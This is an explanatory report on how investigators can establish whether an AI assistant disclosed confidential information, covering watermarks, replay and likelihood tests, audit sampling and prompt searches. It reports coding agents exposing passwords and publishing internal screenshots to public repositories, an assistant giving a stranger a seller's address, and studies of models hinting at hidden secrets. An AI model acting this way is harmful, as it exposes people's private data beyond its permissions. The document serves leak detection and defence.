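Testing more conversations makes false matches more likely. With a million conversations, a threshold of 4.24 would produce about 11 false matches alongside the true one. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the investigator would need a threshold of about 5.6. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the first example, a typical text needs about 350 tokens to reach that threshold. After a rewrite that leaves half the tokens green only as often as chance would predict, it needs about 1,400.

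Using one key per employee is easier. With 1,000 employees, the threshold for the same 1% chance of a false match is about 4.3, and an unedited text of about 200 tokens would typically reach it. The match would identify the employee but not the conversation. An investigator with the stored answers could search that employee's conversations for the text, and might not need the watermark.

No one seems to have published a test of such keys on a deployed assistant. The closest proposal, from Kwok and colleagues, is for collections of documents. They generate 500 invented entries and use a secret key to choose 50 to add to the collection. They suggest that giving each user's copy a different key would allow a stolen copy to be traced. Their main experiments test whether an assistant uses a collection, not whose copy it was.

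A few entries may be enough to identify which copy was stolen. Each entry would appear in about a tenth of the copies. With 1,000 users, an investigator who found three entries from one stolen copy would expect about one innocent user to have all three as well. With five entries, the chance that any innocent user had them all would be below 1%.

If all employees share one assistant, the software would have to show each of them a different set of invented entries. Those entries would appear in an answer only if somebody asked about their subjects or copied large parts of the collection. Marsh asked about a flat near the Leeds office, so the answer would have contained none of them.

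### A match does not prove a disclosure

Even a perfect match does not show that the content was restricted or that the reader was not entitled to it. The software marks an answer about parking the same way as one about the closure, and the company secretary's answers the same way as Marsh's.

A watermark match may not prove that the assistant wrote the text. Tamim and Khan point out that someone may have forged the mark, or that another model may have picked it up by training on marked text. In a leak inquiry, a person who wanted to blame the assistant, or to blame a colleague who has a personal key, would have a reason to forge the mark.

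If the company secretary asks the assistant to draft the announcement of the Leeds closure, and a colleague forwards the draft to a journalist, the investigator would find restricted content with a strong watermark, although the assistant had disclosed nothing improperly. If an employee hears about the closure in a corridor, writes a message about it and asks the assistant to improve the style, the watermark would show that the assistant produced the wording, but the fact came from the employee. To distinguish these cases from an improper disclosure by the assistant, the investigator would need the stored conversation and a record of who was entitled to know about the closure.

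## How can an investigator tell a leak from an invention or another source?

According to a report from September 2026, the AI assistant Instinct showed a user a stranger's financial document. This was a serious disclosure if the document was real, but a language model can also write a convincing bank statement for somebody who does not exist. An invented statement looks the same as a real one in a screenshot, so the screenshots could not show whether the document was real. The assistant's own admission could not show this either.

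Better evidence would have to come from outside the conversation. The stranger or the stranger's bank could compare the account number and amounts with the real ones, and the operator could check whether its software had retrieved such a file for this user.

### What is an assistant's admission worth?

When an investigator asks an assistant about an earlier answer, the model can usually draw only on the text of the conversation. It cannot look up where a document came from unless other software supplies the retrieval records. It writes a plausible reply, and if a worried user has just accused it of leaking something, an apology is plausible whether or not anything leaked.

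An admission is stronger evidence of a leak the more often assistants admit to real leaks than to imagined ones. Suppose an accused assistant admits to a leak in 80% of conversations where one happened and in 70% of those where it made the document up. An investigator who had put the chance of a leak at 50% would then raise it to only 53%. The investigator can measure the second rate by making the same accusation in test conversations where nothing leaked, and needs to check denials the same way.

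*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a more detailed admission, reported in November 2026. An AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, and instead collected all the computer's variables, including live passwords. The assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading whole configuration files across ten sessions.

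An investigator can check these details. The transcripts of the ten sessions should contain the commands that read the files, and the investigator can compare any passwords in the output with the live ones. A model does not remember earlier sessions unless software gives it a record of them, so the agent either had such a record, which the investigator should read directly, or had no basis for the number of sessions it gave. Without the transcripts, the investigator cannot tell from the admission what leaked. "Leaked" could mean either that the passwords entered the model's context and reached the company that runs the model, or that an outsider obtained them, which is much worse.

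Coding agents often leave files that can confirm or contradict what they write about themselves. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in local settings files that Anthropic's coding agent had created and developers had published with their code. Apiiro found another 1,160 in shared settings, chat transcripts and the code's version history. A password in one of these files is evidence of exposure, whatever the agent later writes about it.

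In another case, investigators proved the leak without an admission, by finding the leaked images. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations. The agents could not attach pictures to a proposed code change, so they put them in new public repositories, or online code folders, and linked to them, according to Heaton (2026) in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. The security company Glow found the images there. It then reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory and recorded an agent's reasoning, which included the words "so I created a new public repo". The agent's account was useful because it explained a leak that the images had already proved. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that searched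 only its own GitHub account would have found almost nothing.

A real-world event can also rule out invention. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer a seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The buyer went to the right house, so Muse is unlikely to have invented the address. The visit does not show where Muse got it, which could have been the seller's account, an old message or a public page.

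### The rival explanations

An investigator has to explain both how the assistant came to write the information and how the person who now has it first learned it. The table lists the main alternatives to a leak from a restricted document.

| Explanation | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The assistant invented the content | A real document, or a person with direct knowledge, confirms the specific details |
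| It guessed correctly | The details are too many or too unusual to guess, and the assistant does not produce them without the document |
| It used a public source, or a file the user could open | A search of what was available at the time of the answer finds nothing that contains the fact |
| The model learned it in training | The fact is newer than the model's training data |
| The user supplied it | The fact appears nowhere in the user's messages, uploads or stored memories before the answer |
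| A person told the recipient | The recipient demonstrably did not know the fact before the answer, and no earlier contact explains it |

Inventions and lucky guesses are easy to confuse because the assistant had no source in either case. They differ in whether the result happens to be true. An assistant that makes up an office closure and picks the month at random has a one in twelve chance of picking the right month. An eight-digit account number picked at random has a one in 100 million chance of matching a particular account. An investigator should therefore look at the most specific detail in the answer. In the Instinct case, a correct account number would have been far more informative than a correct name, since names are easy to find or guess.

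To rule out public sources, the investigator has to search what was public when the assistant answered. A web page published after the answer cannot explain it, but a page that has since been deleted might, so the search should include archived copies. For a workplace assistant, it should also include every file the user was allowed to open. If one of those files contains the fact, the assistant may have disclosed nothing, even if it also opened a restricted document.

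It is harder to prove that a person did not pass the information on. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) notes that many organisations assume they will never identify a leaker, although workplaces now document far more of what people do. Messages, calendar entries and printing records may show that somebody mentioned the information before the assistant did. If they show nothing, a person may still have passed it on in conversation.

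Information can also escape through the company that runs the model, and searching the assistant's answers will not show this. In the Dragos test, third parties used the planted links and Amazon cloud credentials, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*.

### Could the model have learned it in training?

Dates are the simplest evidence. A model cannot have memorised a memo written after its training data was collected. If the memo is older, the investigator can check whether the provider trains on customers' files, or test the model for memorisation.

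*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for memorised text that needs only the model's output. At selected points in a document, the researchers ask the model for the next token twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from similar documents added before it. The extracts tend to help the model predict unfamiliar text but disrupt its recall of text it has memorised. In one example, the extracts corrected 2 of a small model's predictions and spoiled 11 for a patent text from its training data. For a newer patent it had not seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

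The researchers tested 11 open models whose training data is known. For each model and dataset, they made 3,200 requests, two for each of 16 points in each of 100 documents. The test's average AUC was 0.952. AUC here is the chance that a dataset the model trained on scores higher than one it did not train on, and guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen datasets, the test identified 89% of the seen ones.

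The result for single documents was much weaker, with an AUC of about 0.74 at the same settings. Lau and colleagues note that older tests of single texts perform close to chance on real training data, partly because a model usually sees each text only about once. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so changes in subject or style could explain some of the difference. The researchers call their results for commercial models "mainly exploratory".

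A company could therefore use this test to find out whether a model was trained on its whole archive, but the result would be weak evidence about a single memo.

### Replaying the question

In a replay test, the investigator gives the assistant the same prompt many times, including the suspect document in the context in only half the runs. If the secret appears often with the document and never without it, the document is a good explanation for the original answer.

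When an investigator removes a document to test whether an answer came from it, everything else has to stay the same, including the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, any stored memories and the other retrieved documents. Removing a document also shortens the context, which alone can change an answer, so replacing it with a harmless document of similar length is better. The investigator can also change only the secret. If a memo gives March as the closing date, the investigator can make a copy that gives May. An assistant that now answers "May" is taking the date from the memo, since neither its training data nor a second document can easily explain the change.

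An investigator needs to run the replay more than once because a model picks each token at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the assistant reveals the secret in 30% of runs when it has the document. A single replay then has a 70% chance of missing the leak, but ten replays have only a 3% chance of all missing it. If the assistant reveals the secret in only 5% of runs, even 20 replays have a 36% chance of missing it. Many systems let the investigator turn the randomness down to zero. This makes the runs more alike, but it tests only the answer produced by always picking the most likely token, which may not be the answer the user received.

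The investigator also needs to repeat the runs without the document. If the secret appears in none of 20 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, again with no appearances. The extra runs matter most for a secret that is easy to guess, such as a month, and less for an account number.

Model updates are a bigger problem, because the operator may replace the model between the leak and the investigation, and the old version may no longer be available. If a replay on the new version produces the secret, it can still show that somebody could get the secret from this document with this question. If the secret does not appear, the new model may just be less likely to disclose it, so the result does not rule out a leak by the old one. The investigator should record the version used in every run and alternate runs with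 and without the document, so that an update halfway through affects both groups equally.

The documents may also have changed. The assistant will no longer retrieve the memo for an ordinary employee once the company has corrected its permissions, and it may find the announcement of the closure instead if the company has made one. A reliable replay therefore needs a saved copy of the original context, which an audit log of file names does not provide. The replay should also run in a separate test system whose tools cannot send real messages, and only people entitled to know the secret should read the results.

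Even a perfect replay shows only what the assistant tends to do with the document, so it can't prove what the assistant did in the original session. The replay is strong evidence of a leak if a trace also shows that the document was in the original context. Without that trace, the assistant might have had the same information from somewhere else.

### Comparing probabilities

A likelihood test uses the answer the assistant gave instead of generating new ones. The investigator calculates the probability the model assigns to that exact answer when the document is in the context and when it is not.

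Multiplying the model's probabilities for all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but that number is tiny, so researchers add the logarithms instead:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | context and earlier tokens).

A log-probability is zero or negative, and one closer to zero means a more probable answer.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant about mortgage terms and receives a 60-token paragraph that includes another borrower's name and loan amount. The investigator suspects a particular loan letter. With the letter in the context, the paragraph has a log-probability of −42. Without it, the figure is −57. The likelihood ratio is

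e^(−42 − (−57)) = e^15 ≈ 3.3 million,

so the model was about 3.3 million times as likely to write this paragraph if it had the letter.

To get the odds of a leak, the investigator has to multiply the ratio of 3.3 million to one by the odds before the test. If those were 1 to 1,000, they are now about 3,300 to 1, but only if "the letter" and "no document" are the only possibilities. The bank's assistant might have taken the same details from somewhere else, as the invented figures in this table illustrate.

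| Context given to the model | Log-probability of the paragraph | Ratio in favour of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The loan letter | −42 | – |
| No document with the details | −57 | 3.3 million |
| A colleague's email summarising the letter | −44 | 7.4 |
| A page that the customer uploaded | −41 | 0.4 |

The uploaded page explains the paragraph slightly better than the letter does. If the customer is the borrower's husband and uploaded the page himself, the bank's assistant only repeated what he had given it. An investigator who compared only the first two rows would have found an enormous ratio and reached the wrong conclusion. A ratio compares two explanations, so almost any document looks like the source when the alternative is very poor. The trace is the best protection against this mistake because it shows which documents were in the context.

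An investigator can also check which tokens produced the difference. If the name and the loan amount account for 13 of the 15 units, the paragraph probably depends on the borrower's details. If the difference is spread evenly, at 0.25 units for each of the 60 tokens, the letter may have influenced only the style.

Large searches need a higher threshold. For answers that a model writes without a given document, the ratio averages 1, because

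Σ P₀(answer) × P₁(answer) / P₀(answer) = Σ P₁(answer) = 1,

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities without and with the document, and the sum covers all possible answers. It follows that an unrelated letter has at most a one in 3.3 million chance of reaching a ratio of 3.3 million. But if the investigator compares the paragraph with a million letters, the chance that some unrelated letter reaches it could be as high as 31%.

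### A likelihood test for leaked instructions

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) uses a related test to protect an operator's standing instructions. Jiang, Jin and He argue that measures of shared wording or similar meaning cannot reliably show how much of the instructions a partial leak contains. Their system therefore checks whether an answer looks as though the model wrote it without the instructions.

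PromptKeeper calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer, given the instructions and the user's question. In the mortgage example with the letter, the average is −42 / 60, or −0.70. Before deployment, the operator collects these averages for many answers written with the instructions and many written without them, and fits a curve to each group. For a new answer, the software compares the heights of the two curves at that answer's average. This check adds little work because the model already produces the probabilities as it writes.

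If the software detects a leak, it has the model write a new answer under harmless dummy instructions of about the same length. A refusal would be simpler, but if an attacker had asked the model to repeat a guess at the instructions, refusing would suggest that the guess was right. An organisation that uses such a system should log both the first answer and the replacement. Otherwise, an investigator who replays a question may get an answer the user never saw.

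Jiang and colleagues start from the assumption that an answer leaks and test whether they can reject it, so their "false positive" is a leak that the test passes as safe. Most other studies would call this a false negative. Their 5% rate for this error is a target used to choose the threshold, not a measured result, and the actual rate depends on how well the two curves describe real answers. They assess the defence by how hard it makes two kinds of attack, which is useful to an operator but does not show an investigator how far to trust a single verdict.

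PromptKeeper also defines a leak very broadly, as any influence of the instructions on an answer. It uses the model's answers to real-world questions, generated with the instructions in place, as a stand-in for leaking answers. If the curve for these answers were exact, a 5% setting would flag 95% of them, including many that reveal nothing confidential. For example, an assistant told to be brief gives brief answers, which are influenced by its instructions but are not a breach. This approach suits an operator who can accept replacing many harmless answers, but an investigator who has to accuse somebody needs a test for the particular secret.

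The main practical obstacle is getting access to the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because providers of closed models did not supply enough information. OpenAI's interface, for example, returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each point, and only for text the model had just written, not for an answer that an investigator supplied. A company that rents its assistant will usually need the provider's help to run a likelihood test. An investigator can calculate the probabilities with a different, open model, but the result describes that model and is only indirect evidence about the assistant.

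### Testing the Leeds answer

The Leeds investigator already knows that the assistant opened the board memo and told Marsh the office closes in March. The memo confirms both the closure and the month, which easily rules out a false invention. A lucky guess is unlikely but possible, because Marsh had asked about a lease and an assistant might make up a reason for recommending a short one.

The assistant also opened the relocation policy, so the investigator should read that next. If the policy gives the closing date and Marsh was allowed to open it, the company has no disclosure by the assistant to explain, but it still has to fix the access to the memo. If the policy does not mention the closure, the investigator searches the other files Marsh could open and the public web as it was that morning. The memo is presumably newer than the model's training data, which the investigator can confirm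 from the memo's date. Marsh's prompt contained no rumour about the closure, but the assistant's memory might contain one from an earlier conversation, so the investigator checks that too.

Suppose none of these sources contains the fact, and the company has a saved copy of the context. The investigator runs Marsh's question 20 times in each of three versions of that context, with these hypothetical results.

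| Version of the context | Answers giving a closure in March | Answers giving a closure in May |
|---|---|---|
| Original memo | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Harmless memo of the same length | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Memo with March changed to May | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The second row alone would leave some doubt, since 20 runs cannot rule out a rate of up to 14%. The third row removes most of that doubt, because the date the assistant gives changes with the date in the memo. If the provider also supplied probabilities, the investigator could compare the answer's log-probability with and without the memo and check whether "closes in March" accounts for most of the difference. The replay results are clear enough that the company could reasonably skip that test.

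If no version of the replay mentioned the closure, the company would have to ask whether the model had changed. The stored answer would still prove what Marsh received, but the memo would be only the likely source of that answer.

None of this shows that Marsh started the talk among the staff. If a colleague's message mentioned the closure the evening before Marsh asked about the lease at 09:14, the rumour began elsewhere, perhaps with somebody on the board. The assistant's disclosure to Marsh would still have been improper if Marsh had no right to know about the closure. If the earliest message came an hour after Marsh's conversation, Marsh is a possible source, but a board member could also have told somebody in that hour, and the assistant's records cannot rule that out.

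## What does it prove when an audit finds nothing?

Suppose the company in the Leeds example has no suspect conversation to start from. It picks 3,000 of the assistant's million stored answers at random, has a model judge check each one for the closure, and finds nothing. The assistant may never have disclosed the closure, or it may have done so in one of the 997,000 unchecked answers, or in one of the 3,000 in a form the judge did not recognise. The company can estimate the risk from unchecked answers, but the risk from disclosures the judge cannot recognise is much harder to estimate.

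### How much does a clean sample rule out?

If a share *p* of all answers are disclosures, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean answers, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is a disclosure.

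This still allows up to 1,000 disclosures in a million answers. Lowering the limit to 100 requires a sample of about 30,000 answers with no disclosures. Even if the search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations had found no copied articles, the limit would have been 0.15 per million, or 1,500 in every 10 billion conversations. A random sample is also unlikely to include a single rare disclosure. If Marsh's answer was the only disclosure in the million, a sample of 3,000 had a 0.3% chance of including it.

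The rule of three assumes that the judge recognises every disclosure it sees. Vets have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to show that a country's cattle are free from a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...*, give the chance that such a survey finds at least one case. If *r* is the test's recall, it is

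1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

Setting this to 95% gives a limit of about 3/(*rn*), so halving the recall doubles the limit.

| Recall | Limit after 3,000 clean answers | Disclosures this allows in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| 8% | 1.25% | 12,500 |

The last row uses the recall that El Yagoubi and colleagues measured for a search for planted markers.

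The relevant recall is that of the whole procedure, including the review of positive results. Meletis and colleagues note that researchers usually assume a survey has no false positives, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or reject it. Reviewers in an audit also check every positive result, but each real disclosure they reject by mistake lowers the recall.

An error in the set-up can reduce an audit's recall to zero, and then a clean result sets no limit on how many disclosures the log may contain. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. These were defects such as losing track of the customer's order, not leaks. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote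 notes about possible defects in 125, but the check ignored the notes and failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An investigator can look for this kind of problem by adding a few known disclosures to a copy of the log and checking whether they appear in the final report.

There is a standard way to correct a measured rate for a judge's mistakes, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out. If the judge flags a share *a* of the answers and has a false positive rate *f*, the estimated true rate is

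(*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This does not help with a clean audit. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the judge flags nothing and never raises false alarms, the estimate is zero whether its recall is 90% or 9%. The company should therefore report the upper limit and the recall it assumed.

Being 95% confident in a limit also does not mean that there is a 95% chance the assistant kept the secret. That chance depends on how likely a leak was before the audit. Suppose staff are already talking about the closure, and the investigator puts the chance that the assistant leaked it at 80%. If the audit would find such a leak nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to

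(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%.

If the investigator had started at 10%, the same result would lower it to about 1%.

An investigator can learn more from the same effort by first checking where disclosures are most likely. Vets test the herds most at risk, and a company can start with conversations in which the assistant opened restricted documents. Vets also account for infections clustering in a few herds. Disclosures may cluster too, because one wrong permission can affect a whole team. Finding none in 3,000 answers is therefore weaker evidence if the answers went to 30 people than if they went to 3,000.

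### What can a set of test prompts miss?

An organisation can also test the assistant directly by asking it for the secret in many ways. Feng and Stiller measured how many leaks a limited test of this kind misses. They used two open models with planted codes, like those in their comparison of judges, and trained them to refuse requests for the codes. They trained each model to three levels of refusal and used eight codes at each level, which gave 48 pairs of code and model version.

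For each code, the researchers wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight ways of setting the scene, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones revealed the code. At least one prompt did so in 30 of the 48 pairs. Among those 30, the number of prompts that revealed the code ranged from one to 722, and 13 pairs had seven or fewer.

Suppose that *w* of *N* prompts leak and a tester picks *B* of them at random. The chance of missing every leak is

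C(*N* − *w*, *B*) / C(*N*, *B*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks and the tester tries 256, this is the share of prompts that the tester does not try, 3,840 / 4,096 = 93.75%. If ten leak, the tester has to miss all ten, and the chance is about 0.9375¹⁰, or 52%.

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
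|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 10 | 52% | about 1,060 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |

A tester who makes 256 random checks would miss every leak 41% of the time, on average across the 30 leaking pairs. Most of these misses come from the 13 pairs with very few leaking prompts. A tester who finds nothing in those 256 checks can be 95% confident only that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak.

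Feng and Stiller tried a method that prioritises prompts similar to those that have already leaked. With 256 checks, it typically found 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but it still missed every leak in 43% of the pairs. Until the first leak is found, there is nothing to compare prompts with, so the method is better for measuring a known problem than for discovering one.

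Trying all 4,096 prompts could also miss a leak. In one pair, none of them revealed the code when the researchers ran them one at a time, but a separate search with other prompts recovered it. One of the 4,096 also revealed that code when run in batches of eight. Across all the pairs, 2,658 combinations of prompt and code leaked in at least one of these two set-ups, and 342 of them (13%) leaked in only one. Repeating the one-at-a-time run on the same equipment gave identical answers. A clean result therefore applies only to the prompts the tester used and the way the system ran them.

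### Why is it so hard to prove that no prompt leaks?

Anyone who has a leaking prompt can prove that it leaks by running it and reading the answer, but proving that no prompt leaks requires ruling out every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. That is too many to try, so a proof would need a shortcut based on how the model works.

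Feng and Stiller prove that no shortcut can be fast for every model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their argument uses logic puzzles made of on-off switches and conditions such as "switch A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Checking whether a given setting of the switches meets all the conditions is quick. But no known method can always tell quickly whether such a setting exists, and trying them all is impractical because 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings.

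For any puzzle that asks for a setting of switches that meets a list of conditions, one can build a model that reads each prompt as a setting and reveals a secret exactly when that setting meets every condition. Proving that this model never leaks is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for certifying any model would also solve every puzzle of this kind. Deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Certification is generally harder still if the model chooses its words at random and the aim is to show that no prompt causes a leak more than, say, 1% of the time.

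These results concern the hardest possible models, and a particular assistant might be easier to certify. Feng and Stiller describe several cases where certification is feasible. If users can only choose from a short menu of questions and the model always gives the same answer to each, a tester can try them all. A fast method also exists for certain very simple models that process short stretches of neighbouring tokens and then combine the results once across the whole text. The method goes through the text in order and needs to track only the last few tokens. But if the model combines information across the whole text twice, certification can become hard again, and commercial models combine it many times.

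The most practical case is a filter on the answers. If a reliable program checks every answer and replaces any that contains the code with a fixed safe reply, no prompt can get the assistant to send an answer that the program recognises as a leak. The company can be sure of this without analysing the model. However, the guarantee covers only what the program recognises, which could include a 16-character code but not every way of saying that the Leeds office is closing.

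Searching past conversations avoids this problem because the stored answers are a finite list. The company can check all million of them, which removes sampling error and leaves only missing records and the detector's mistakes as sources of error. As in the ChatGPT case, though, neither kind of check can replace the other. Past conversations don't include the new questions a user may ask tomorrow, and the assistant that a tester probes today may have had a different model or different documents last month.

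### Leaks that a reader would not see

Even a complete search misses a leak if nothing in the answer looks like the secret. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a four-digit code and told it not to reveal the code. They then asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded any list that contained the code, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed from the code by one digit.

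The remaining lists looked harmless, but the code had slightly changed the probability of each number the model wrote. As in the likelihood test for a suspect document, the researchers put other possible codes into the same instructions and calculated how probable each one made the lists. They added up the log-probabilities for about 20 lists and chose the code with the highest total. This method identified 24 of 50 codes exactly and ranked the true code among the top five for 36. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries.

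The attack works only under narrow conditions. The observer needs the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a close approximation of its instructions, and the format of the secret. In small tests on two other models, the method recovered one of six codes from one model and none of six from the other. It worked much less well when a different model was used to calculate the probabilities. The lists also have to vary. When the researchers asked for numbers between 1 and 10, the model wrote nearly the same list each time, and a simpler test that chose among five possibilities did no better than chance.

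Recovering a secret may not always require access to the model's weights. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports that trained decoders recovered four-digit secrets exactly from the ordinary outputs of eight proprietary models in 82% of cases.

For most workplace audits this matters little. An employee like Marsh who reads a list of numbers learns nothing about the code, so no information has reached anyone. The risk is greater if a company builds a public assistant on an open model and puts a password in its instructions, because a determined outsider could collect many answers and analyse them. An auditor with the model's weights could run the same calculation on the stored answers, but failing to recover the password would not show that a better decoder would fail too. Keeping passwords out of the context is safer, as Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend.

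A secret can also influence what a model writes about. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word such as "violin", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser, by default the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to say which belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Each model faced about 420 of these choices, with every pair of stories shown in both orders because some guessers tended to prefer the first.

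| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but Sonnet's story for "violin" described a stringed instrument and a bow. Stricter instructions made the models write about something conspicuously different. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and driving too fast. Under these instructions, the guesser usually picked the wrong story, which is also informative because reversing its choice would have been right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4.

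Short jokes revealed nothing because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. With five-paragraph essays, only Llama did clearly better than chance, and office writing is probably closer to these essays than to stories. Holtzman and West also used single-word secrets in very short prompts, which gave the model little else to attend to, and they did not test human readers. Choosing between two stories is much easier than searching a log for one fact. The results are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary answer about parking would reveal the Leeds closure, but they show that removing a word from an answer may not remove that word's influence on the answer.

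### A secret spread over many conversations

Some secrets can be found only by comparing several answers. When Sonnet was told to avoid any association with each story's secret, it set 10 or 11 of the 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. A reader could learn little from that story alone, but someone who read all 15 could narrow the search for the "lighthouse" story to the four or five set elsewhere.

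Answers that seem harmless separately can reveal private information when combined, which researchers call compositional leakage or the mosaic effect. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies it with several AI agents that each hold part of a table. One agent might match customer numbers to names and another might match the same numbers to products, so anyone who questions both can work out who bought what. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) adds that an observer can question one assistant repeatedly and compare its answers over time.

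In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in an agent's web searches. They wrote 1,001 research questions, most of which required the agent to combine a company's private documents with public web pages. A second model saw only the searches, in order, and tried to work out private facts. In one example, the agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a firm called Lee's Market, then included the figure 15% in a search on another subject. Together, the three searches suggested that the firm's traffic grew by 15%, though no single search stated it.

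When the agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, its searches at least partly revealed a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model to protect private information cut this to 6.5% and improved its answers. The researchers designed the tasks to make leaks likely, so these are not rates for normal use. All the searches in a task came from one agent, which made them easy to link. An investigator could not repeat this analysis from Copilot's audit log alone, because the log leaves out the search terms.

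Separate conversations are harder to link. Suppose Marsh asks the assistant three questions over a month. It replies that the Leeds meeting rooms are open for booking until 31 March, that the Leeds cleaning contract ends the same day without a renewal, and that the York office is adding 40 desks in April. A judge that checks each answer separately would probably pass all three, even with information about the closure. Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering judge had similar trouble within a single conversation. It was better at catching faults visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic, than those that depended on earlier replies.

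To find such a disclosure, the company would have to keep the text of the answers for the whole period and recognise the same person across accounts and devices. It would also need a way to decide which answers to combine, because a thousand answers about Leeds can form about 166 million groups of three, far too many to check one by one.

A more practical method is to collect every answer about Leeds that one person received, put them in date order, and ask a model that does not know the secret what the company is planning. This extends the test for implied leaks that Das and colleagues use on single conversations. The investigator should repeat the test with only the information the person was entitled to have, because the closure might be easy to guess from that alone. The investigator can keep the collection small by starting with people who received answers drawn from restricted documents,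 but this will miss a secret that the assistant revealed through harmless files.

The three answers might have gone to three different colleagues who then compared them. Pooling the whole team's answers could show that together they implied the closure, but not that anyone combined them. A larger pool also gives the model more material for guesses, so it will probably raise more false alarms. There seems to be no published test of this kind of search on an assistant's stored conversations. A company that runs such a search and finds nothing therefore has no measured recall to put into the formula 3/(*rn*), and cannot say how many disclosures of this kind it may have missed.

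## What must be kept, who may read it, and who must be told?

To detect that an assistant revealed a secret piece by piece, an investigator needs the text of many people's conversations over weeks or months. Most of that text has nothing to do with the leak. Employees ask assistants about illnesses, grievances and job applications, and the answers may quote contracts and payslips. A company that stores all this to investigate a few disclosures creates a second collection of sensitive data, which can also leak.

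### When the records themselves leak

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models, had left a storage folder open to the public. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the folder held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. The logs contained prompts, answers, times and model names, which are the details an investigator would want. Some also contained home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 compressed files held conversation summaries and documents users had attached.

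Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Its customers may never have heard of 302.ai, so they had no way to judge how safe their messages were.

The files went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, but outsiders would not normally see a company's record of who opened its files. The leak was in 302.ai's storage, and nothing suggests that any of the models disclosed anything.

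Similar mistakes have exposed far more conversations. In 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations*, a security researcher named Harry describes accessing 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI through a misconfigured database. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations with toys made by Bondu.

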